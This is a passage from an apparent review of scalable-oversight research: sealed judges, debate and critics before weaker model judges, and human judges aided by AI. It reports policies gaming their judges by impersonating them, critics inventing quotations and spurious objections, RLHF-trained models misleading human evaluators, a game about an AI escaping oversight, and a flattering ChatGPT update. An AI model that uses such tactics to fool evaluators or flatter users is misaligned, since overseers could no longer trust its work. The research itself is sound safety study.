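An evaluator can also get worse because the policy it judges has become too successful. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) followed self-improving robot and driving policies over several generations. In the robot experiments, a simulated arm had to put groceries in a basket. A classifier judged whether each attempt had succeeded from its last camera images. The policy trained on the attempts the classifier accepted, and the classifier trained on its own labels.

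In one run, the policy succeeded at every attempt in a training batch. After learning from that batch, the classifier accepted all 36 of the next policy's failures in a test as successes. A copy frozen before the first generation accepted none of them, and neither did five models from outside the loop. A classifier trained only on successes can fit its data perfectly by calling everything a success. The updates caused mistakes of this kind in three generations of the run.

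Keeping the classifier frozen would not have solved every problem. In another generation, the arm often held the object at the edge of the basket without letting go, and the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures as successes. The frozen copy was just as confident about the two failures that Huang and colleagues examined, so the policy was exploiting a weakness the classifier had from the start. Over all 114 generations, using the frozen classifier would have changed seven decisions about whether a new policy was better, but every run would have kept the same policy.

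The driving experiments compared two ways of updating a judge that predicted a simulator's driving score, which runs from 0 to 1. In some runs the judge learned from the simulator's true scores for new situations, and in others it learned to prefer its own previous choices. In the first generation, it overstated the policy's improvement by 0.045 with true scores and by 0.095 with its own labels. It replaced the policy with a worse one in all three runs with its own labels and in none of the three runs with true scores.

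### Keeping the final decision outside the loop

Yang and colleagues warn that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, the reported scores can keep rising while performance by any independent standard stalls or falls. Huang and colleagues propose having a "sealed" judge, whose data and scores stay hidden from the training process, decide whether to accept each new policy. The original judge still guides training. The sealed judge tests the old and new policies in the same situations and accepts the new one only if it is clearly better. Its statistical test limits the chance of accepting a worse policy to 5%, however often the researchers check the results along the way.

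Having both judges score every generation also shows why a reported improvement was false:

reported gain − sealed gain = judge error + transfer gap

Judge error is how far the training judge overstates the gain on the cases it sees. The transfer gap is the part of the true gain on those cases that doesn't carry over to new ones. For the driving judge that learned from its own labels, the difference in the first generation was 0.095, of which 0.070 was judge error and 0.025 was the transfer gap.

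A more accurate judge inside the loop can reduce only the first part. In a separate set of driving runs, the policies really improved by about 0.05 on the loop's own test cases but got worse by about 0.09 in Boston, a city held out of training. A perfect judge of the loop's own cases would have kept 8 of these 15 policies. About 70% of the drop appeared on new recordings from the training cities, so the policies had adapted more to particular recordings than to particular cities.

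The sealed test worked well when there was a real improvement to find. Among pairs of driving policies with a known difference, it accepted 11 of 12 improvements and none of 59 losses. In a driving loop designed to produce real gains, the score rose from 0.638 to 0.674 with the sealed judge but only to 0.649 with the loop's own judge, because the loop's judge missed most of the gains. Using the true scores on the loop's own cases gave the best result, 0.689, so some improvement was lost to the sealed judge's caution. For the robot arm, the choice of judge made little difference. The success rate rose by an average of 18 percentage points with the sealed judge and 21 with the classifier, although the sealed judge's policies did slightly better from new starting positions.

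The researchers also tested a published driving policy on a real electric van, with a safety driver who didn't know which version was running. A version trained further in simulation got further round a bend than the original in all six paired drives, by about 10 metres on average, but neither version finished the route. This shows that a physical test can serve as a sealed judge, though the experiment covered only one training step, not a repeated cycle of improvement.

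A sealed judge has to be accurate as well as independent. In the simulations it had the ground truth, because the simulator recorded whether the object was in the basket. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with a model that judges from images, that model accepted 24% of failures and rejected 18% of successes. Sealing such a judge makes its mistakes harder for the policy to exploit, but doesn't correct them.

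Even a secret test gives away some information if developers use it repeatedly. Every generation of the driving policies was tested on the same pool of Boston recordings, and each decision to keep or reject a policy affected what the loop trained next. One decision per generation reveals very little, whereas agents in Anthropic's search for weak-to-strong methods received a score for every submission, and some exploited those scores.

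## Critics and debaters before a weaker model judge

Another way to keep a judge accurate is to help it without changing it. In the simplest version, a second model looks for faults in the policy's answer, and the judge reads the answer and the critique before deciding. In theory, debate can lead a weak judge to the right verdict if both sides argue perfectly. Real models don't, so researchers have tested how much the help improves the judge's accuracy, first with untrained debaters and more recently during reinforcement learning.

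### Debate without training

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of helping a judge model answer two-choice questions, using nine sets of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments, and four models of varying ability acted as judges. In a debate, two copies of Gemini argued for opposite answers. In "consultancy", a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask that copy questions.

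Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task, but consultancy is easy to beat because half of its arguments are for the wrong answer. A judge answering the question alone is harder to beat. When the debaters could read an article hidden from the judge, all but the weakest judge did better with debate than alone. Judges did better still when they were given the article themselves.

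When nothing was hidden from the judge, as in mathematics and general science questions, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) but made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, did better without debate. Extra rounds of argument had no significant effect.

Debate looked more useful when the model could choose which answer to defend, as a model in training would. Without an opponent, judges believed the model about as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. Adding an opponent led them to reject many more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

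These tests measured the judge's verdicts, not what a model trained on them would learn. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from late 2024, this was the main gap in the research, because debate could make a supervisor more accurate but nobody had shown that training with it makes a model more truthful. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did train debaters, but on a reading task in which each debater had to defend an assigned answer, so it also measured success by the judge's accuracy.

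### Training a critic alongside the policy

In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a policy overtook its frozen judge and then learned to fool it. The experiment also tested whether a critic could prevent this. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school pupils. The judge could solve about two-thirds of them, slightly more than the policy could at the start.

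Each training example went as follows:

1. The policy reasons in private and writes a solution.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, writes a critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six of the eight votes accept the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

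Both roles update the same model, and the judge never changes. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that used them as the reward. These were the highest accuracies on problems held out of training:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

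PGR is therefore (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 0.45. The gain is only about two points, based on comparing three runs without a critic to four with one. The ceiling comes from a single run.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts 63 of the right solutions and 6 of the 30 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.69. A judge that accepts all 70 right solutions and 27 of the wrong ones has an MCC of only 0.27, although 73% of its verdicts are correct.

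Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily as the policy learned to fool it. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. A developer without the answers can't tell when to stop training, so this stability makes the critic more useful than the two points alone suggest. But training with a critic is slower, because only half of each batch trains the solver and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

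The policy trained without a critic learned crude ways to win, such as inserting comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The policy trained with a critic didn't learn these tactics, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

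Tricks like these may also carry over to new problems more easily than skill does. Reward from the judge rose almost as much on new problems as on the training problems, but the gap was much larger when the reward came from the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge tends to have the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, learning to fool the judge on a few prompts might affect the policy's behaviour on many others.

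### Why critiques had to be short

The critic also fooled the judge. The judge favoured long arguments, so in early runs with no length limit, the critic's critiques grew until it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that the policy's accuracy then collapsed.

They solved this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and deducting reward for going over. The critic could still reason privately at any length. With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, though the solver's accuracy held up. A word limit can protect the judge from bad arguments, but it may also leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

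Even with the limits, the critic was far from an honest reviewer. It pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems and demanded in capital letters that the judge reject the solution. Some critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions. They often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, because the reward for winning had overridden the instruction. Kenton and colleagues can tolerate a fair amount of this behaviour, since they keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who should make the strongest case regardless of the truth.

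Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a similar experiment on easier competition problems, in which a Qwen3 policy became more accurate while its critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Some critics first called a solution correct, then called it wrong in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver could presumably still learn because correct solutions did better on average than wrong ones.

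### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues expected a judge that couldn't solve the problems to depend more on the debate. To test this, they stopped the judge from reasoning and limited its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words. A critique made this weakened judge harder to fool, and letting the solver reply to the critique made it harder still, although a reply made no difference with the normal judge. Training with the weakened judge and a reply produced a policy almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critique alone.

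The arguments that produced this improvement were often bad. Against the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver answered with accusations and capital letters. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw a reply. A second round can therefore partly make up for a weak judge, which is encouraging, but the result would be more reassuring if the improvement had come from better arguments.

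Better arguments may be hard to learn because the judge doesn't reward them reliably. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic trained directly on the correct answers learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too noisy. A critic that can recognize a wrong solution can therefore still fail to convince the judge that it is wrong.

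Another test instructed the solver to answer incorrectly. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as before, with or without a critic. This is a mild test, because solving the problem was the easiest way to earn reward. A model that had learned to mislead people in earlier training might not stop so readily.

### When an untrained critic helps

Critics can also help without any training, though not always. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic decide for itself whether to agree with a solution. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems or on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, and compared debate with a version of consultancy in which the solver defends its own answer. Later, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

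The judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. This penalises a judge that calls every answer right. If 60.8% of answers are right, such a judge is correct 60.8% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 0.378.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer alone | Answer and defence | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
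| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
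| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly beat the solver's own defence in five of the eight rows. In one of the five, mathematics with gpt-oss, this was only because the defence had made the judge worse. The judge scored 0.750 when it saw just the answer and 0.746 after a full debate. In the other four rows, the judge scored higher after a debate than with the answer alone, and a single critique provided nearly all of that improvement.

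For the original five pairings, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better at recognising correct solutions than the judge was with only the answer, and the judge also checked the critic's claims. On the three pairings that met both conditions, debate reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. The other two met neither. In a review of the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts, the researchers found that it had checked the solution for itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31% and mostly summarised what the critic had said. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the pairings that benefited were also the most capable.

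Even judges that benefited from a critic may have relied on it heavily. In the later analysis, Elasky and colleagues report that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this gap is due to difficulty, since critics make more mistakes on hard questions. But the researchers think much of the gain probably comes from the critic's better judgement, which the judge "rubber-stamps". A commenter objected that this is a more elaborate way of grading rather than a debate, and Elasky and colleagues agree that their critic isn't adversarial. Unlike a critic trained to win, it gained nothing by misleading the judge.

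### Whether the critic needs training

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n selection as a cheap substitute for training. For each of 28 questions in programming, formal mathematics and visual logic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500 per question. A weaker model scored the resulting debates. The researchers could then select more strongly for winning solutions, winning critiques, or both.

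Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone sometimes lowered their accuracy, notably in programming. Adding one ordinary critique prevented this. Also selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference, although the method was too noisy to detect a small effect. Replies to critiques improved accuracy in programming and logic but reduced it in formal mathematics, where letting the solver reason at greater length worked better.

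This seems to conflict with a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which preliminary training runs with frozen critics did no better than training without a critic. They concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. The two experiments differ in how long the solver has to adapt. Best-of-n selection picks the answer to each question that best survives critique, but it can't teach the solver a trick that works on every question. Over a long training run, the solver can learn what a frozen critic misses, just as it learns what a frozen judge misses. Arcadia Alignment also thinks that training the critic might start to matter once the solver has learned to beat an untrained critic.

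Several differences may explain why Kenton and colleagues' critic did less harm to the judge than the critic in the Qwen3 experiment. Kenton and colleagues set strict word limits, whereas the Qwen3 critic could write up to 768 tokens, nearly four times the length of the longest critique they allowed. The Qwen3 critic also spoke last, after the solver's reply, while Kenton and colleagues ended their longer debates with the solver. The Qwen3 policy could already solve most of its problems before training, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team had to limit the policy's reasoning. If most solutions are already correct, a critic that earns reward only for rejections has few real mistakes to find and more reason to invent them. Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

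### Success rates as the capability gap grows

All of these experiments use judges fairly close in ability to the models they judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the gap widens. They had language models of many different abilities play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it. From the results they calculated Elo ratings for each role, which give the overseer's chance of winning:

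chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with the same rating, and about a 9% chance if the opponent is 400 points ahead. These ratings are specific to each game. To relate them to general ability, the researchers compared them with the models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes, and fitted a line for each role. If the line is steeper for overseers than for opponents, oversight gets easier as both sides improve.

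They then considered overseeing a much stronger model in stages, with each model that passes becoming the overseer of the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If a plan has two steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole plan succeeds 64% of the time. The last column gives the estimated success rate with the best number of steps, when the final opponent is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

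| Game | Overseer's task | As general ability rises | Estimated success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters' results stay level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
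| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | Overseers improve, opponents stay level | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate is much higher than the other games', but the percentages aren't comparable. Engels and colleagues point out that a judge that tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time in Debate. The measured rate is less than two points above that. In the other games, an overseer playing at random almost never wins.

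The slopes may be more informative, but they also need careful interpretation. In Backdoor Code, more capable opponents won more often because more of their programs worked, not because they hid the malicious behaviour better. In debate, the judges improved on three sets of questions but barely on a fourth.

The estimates also assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the data and that success at one step doesn't affect the next. If a model that evaded oversight then helped the next one do the same, the true success rate would be lower. A single measure of the gap may also miss important factors, since Wang found that a judge's quality predicted reward hacking better than its lead over the policy did.

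### What mathematics leaves out

Most of these experiments use mathematics, code or logic because the researchers can check the answers. This may make debate look worse than it is in one respect, because Kenton and colleagues' judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. Even if the critic exposed a bad step, the answer might still be right, so the judge might have to solve the problem anyway. A judge that only had to assess the argument could reject it once the critic had shown the flaw.

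Mathematics is probably too favourable a test in other respects. A critic can point to a false line of algebra, or to an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can confirm it. In a dispute about whether a report is fair or a research plan is wise, the critic may have nothing comparable to point to. Kenton and colleagues expect a model judge to be much worse at telling a sound argument from a flattering or merely plausible one in such disputes.

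In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of factual disputes about little-known developments in science and technology, without giving it any information the judges lacked. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be chance (p = 0.068). Most other settings showed no comparable gain.

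Panels of three to seven model judges didn't significantly improve accuracy, whether they voted or discussed the question. When all the members were copies of one model, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer accepted the right one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

Known answers also helped Kenton and colleagues design their debates, because they could measure accuracy to check that their word limits worked. Without known answers, a developer would notice a critic that wins nearly every debate, but not one whose false objections succeed slightly more often as training goes on. For tasks without known answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and treating the verdicts of a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as the correct answers.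 That judge would have to resist the arguments that fool the smaller one, but in Liu and colleagues' experiment the same arguments fooled both the gold judge and the judge used in training.

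## People judging work beyond their own ability

Most reward models learn from human labels, and developers often test AI judges by comparing their verdicts with people's. Researchers have therefore tested how well people judge work they couldn't do themselves, and whether AI help improves or worsens their judgement.

### Non-experts with an AI assistant

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. The name comes from choosing a model whose ability lies between that of two groups of people. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one doctor, along with plenty of outdated and false claims. People with no medical training try to get reliable advice from it without asking doctors or reading the medical literature. When these people think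 they have succeeded, doctors grade the results. The researchers then improve the method and try again, hoping to find one that works the first time without help from experts.

Their own experiment was the first test of the idea, in a simplified form. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an assistant of 52 billion parameters. One group took exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school, university and professional subjects. The other had five minutes to answer each question about a 5,000-word story from a dataset called QuALITY. Reading one of these stories normally takes 15 to 30 minutes. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it:

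| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person, unaided | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant did better than either people or the model alone. They closed about 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions, and 63% on the stories. But Bowman and colleagues hired only five people for each task and excluded the best one from each group, because those two scored 84% and 89% unaided and so hardly counted as non-experts.

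Participants learned to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked it about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation each time so it couldn't stick to an earlier claim. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

The assistant also made people more confident, sometimes too much so. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. Even when the combined vote of four assisted people had the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories. A developer who used only these answers as training labels would still have many wrong labels.

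The test was easier than real supervision in one important way, because participants saw the correct answer after each question. This probably taught them little about the subjects, which varied widely, but it let them learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. On a task that nobody can check, they would have to guess which ways worked.

### Policies trained to win approval

Judging may be harder if the model has been rewarded for winning approval on the same task. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from two models of about 7 billion parameters, each before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a QuALITY story was right. For the programming task, ten students with Python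 experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

For reading, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY stories and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

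| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

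Training hardly improved the accuracy of the models' answers. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained models. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training its inventions were more convincing, with plausible statistics and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. The programming model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others. Its programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of following the logic. One program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Before training, the model's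 attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to spot.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, though it doesn't show that ordinary RLHF would have the same flaws.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the experiment's code. Training cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward models never saw the stories at all. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, but it could still earn reward for answers that sounded convincing. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators face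 it too.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. This time they gave the reward model and the policy the full stories, used a newer policy model, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking didn't return. So the missing text explains why the policy didn't learn to answer correctly, but it doesn't fully explain the reward hacking. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had also truncated about a third of the programming prompts.

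The original study remains good evidence that training can make a model's wrong answers much more convincing to people, but it's much weaker evidence about how often ordinary RLHF does this. The reading experiment most resembles a situation where neither the policy nor the evaluator can find the right answer, which could happen at the limits of a policy's ability.

AI-written critiques might help people judge work beyond their own ability. Saunders and colleagues studied such critiques in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues studied critiques of bugs in code in 2024. Wen and colleagues note that the 2022 study, unlike most research on AI help for evaluators, tested subtle, misleading errors. AI critics can also invent errors. In the Qwen3 experiment that Kenton and colleagues contrast with their own, the critic learned to exploit a model judge with spurious objections. A person with three minutes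 to decide might not recognize these objections as spurious either.

### Why early debate studies disagreed

The first debates with human judges gave disappointing results. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for the right and wrong answers to questions about QuALITY stories and support their arguments with quotations. They gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose an answer. All the workers could see the story, but some also saw the quotations, and others saw both the quotations and the arguments. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments had no clear benefit.

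Perhaps the arguments didn't help because neither side replied to the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues added counter-arguments, extended the time limit to five minutes per judgement and kept only the best 16 of 32 judges. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments. When the researchers gave them a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

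*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes an experiment in which another team, led by Julian Michael, Salsabila Mahdi and David Rein, got better results with the same stories a year later. They recruited members of New York University's debating team, who took part for several hours a week over several months. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted and could question both sides. Judges reached about 84% accuracy in the later stages. They did about 10 points better with debate than with consultancy, where a lone debater argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate transcripts were 68% as long as consultancy transcripts.

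In 2024, Khan and colleagues ran similar tests with AI debaters. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, people again judged better with debate than with consultancy and weren't overconfident. Kenton and colleagues note that the 2023 team had found no such benefit when GPT-4 did the debating, so stronger debaters may explain the different result.

The two groups of studies also used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues compared debates with a judge who already had quotations chosen by both sides, which included much of the evidence a debate would bring out. The later studies compared debate with consultancy, which is much easier to beat. The disagreement probably comes partly from this choice of baseline, partly from the greater practice and the chance to ask questions, and partly from hiding the story.

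### Hidden information and missing ability

Hiding the story from the judge creates a knowledge gap between debater and judge that researchers can easily control. It also gives debate an obvious way to help. If the debaters disagree about whether a character lied, and one quotes the sentence that proves it, the judge learns something new and can understand it immediately.

A gap in ability is harder to close than a gap in information. Bowman points out that if a debate about a story goes on long enough, the debaters will eventually quote the whole story, and the judge can read it. But if a chemist and a dishonest opponent debated the structure of a molecule, both could quote real papers, and a judge who had never studied chemistry might not understand which quotation mattered or whether a conclusion followed from it. Even quoting the entire chemistry literature wouldn't give the judge the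 expertise to evaluate it.

For a more realistic gap, David Rein and colleagues created GPQA, a set of questions written by people with PhD-level training in biology, physics or chemistry. Another specialist in the same subfield can answer them, but experts in other fields do poorly even after half an hour or more with internet access. When Bowman described GPQA in 2023, language models weren't good enough at these questions to debate them. They have since become good enough, so researchers could now run such debates with human judges.

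The hidden-story studies are still relevant to supervision, because people often lack time to read everything an AI system has read. They are less informative about cases where the judge has all the evidence and still can't follow the reasoning.

### Newer trials on disputed facts

Later trials replaced short stories with factual claims, some of which people already had strong opinions about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as one comparing how well cloth and surgical masks block viruses. They gave an answer, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or a single consultant over three rounds, then answered again. The models had relevant scientific sources to cite.

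Carro and colleagues also tested people on the kind of Claude Opus 4.5 debates they gave to model judges. Each of the 507 participants took part in only one session, in which they chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic, for instance that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

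| Trial | What people saw | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, main group | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| | Debate, before a discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

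The 16-point gain in the main group probably overstates the benefit. That group started below 50%, so even people who changed their minds at random would have improved on average. Its final score corresponds to 53 right answers out of 92, which on its own isn't clearly better than guessing. The other two groups started near 50% and gained 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. Together, the three groups suggest a real but modest benefit, perhaps 10 points.

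In the COVID-19 trial, the advantage of debate over consultancy was much larger for people with mainstream views than for sceptics. The mainstream group's final accuracy was 71.1% after debates and about 56% after consultancy. Sceptics finished at 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.2). The consultant was persuasive whether or not it was arguing for the truth. When it was, 75% of judges who had started with the wrong answer changed to the right one, but when it argued for a falsehood, only 49% of judges who had started with the right answer kept it.

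In Carro and colleagues' trial, discussing the debate with other people after reading it didn't help, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Combining judgements without discussion looked more promising. When the researchers grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Confidence also helped show which judgements to trust. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they supplied only 28% of the judgements. Even the experienced judges in the 2023 story debates confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of questions.

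Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, rather than when it has to change an existing belief. This would explain the earlier results with hidden stories. It may also explain their own results, because their participants knew little about the topics and the model knew a great deal. The questions required unfamiliar facts but no long chains of reasoning. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them.

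Neither trial trained its debaters to persuade human judges, so the results don't show whether debate would protect people from a policy that has learned what they believe over a long training run. The experiments with model judges suggest that the critic might learn to exploit people too.

### Questions without an answer key

All these trials needed someone who already knew the answer. People who had read the whole story supplied the answers for QuALITY, and experts had checked the COVID-19 claims against scientific papers. Applying the results to superhuman work relies on an analogy, which *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains: if a method lets non-experts supervise a model as well as experts could, then experts using the same method should be able to supervise a model that surpasses them.

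Trials that check non-experts' answers against experts' can reveal mistakes that only the non-experts make. But if both make the same mistake, the expert's wrong answer becomes the ground truth, and the trial counts the mistake as a success. Bowman worries that people may keep making the same mistakes on some topics or kinds of argument however much training they get, and thinks there is little good evidence about how common such topics and arguments are.

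Some answers may also have no explanation simple enough for any person to follow. More practice wouldn't help a judge with these, and a debate of quotations and short arguments might never reach a point the judge could check. Bowman would accept a method that left such questions unresolved, provided its confident verdicts were reliable. But the judge would then have to recognise when an argument was too difficult, instead of accepting the side that sounded better.

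Bowman's plan is to train judges extensively on questions with known answers and then have them judge harder and less familiar ones. Researchers can try out part of this plan by training judges in one subject and testing them in another, where specialists know the answers. If accuracy falls sharply between two ordinary subjects, researchers have little reason to trust the judges on superhuman work. If accuracy holds up, that is encouraging, but researchers still won't have measured it on questions that no specialist can answer.

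## Evidence from deployed systems and frontier research

Developers of deployed systems usually change several things at once and have no complete set of right answers, so their reports are weaker evidence about causes than designed experiments. These reports can still show whether the failures researchers produce with small models also happen in products and in real research.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

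In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

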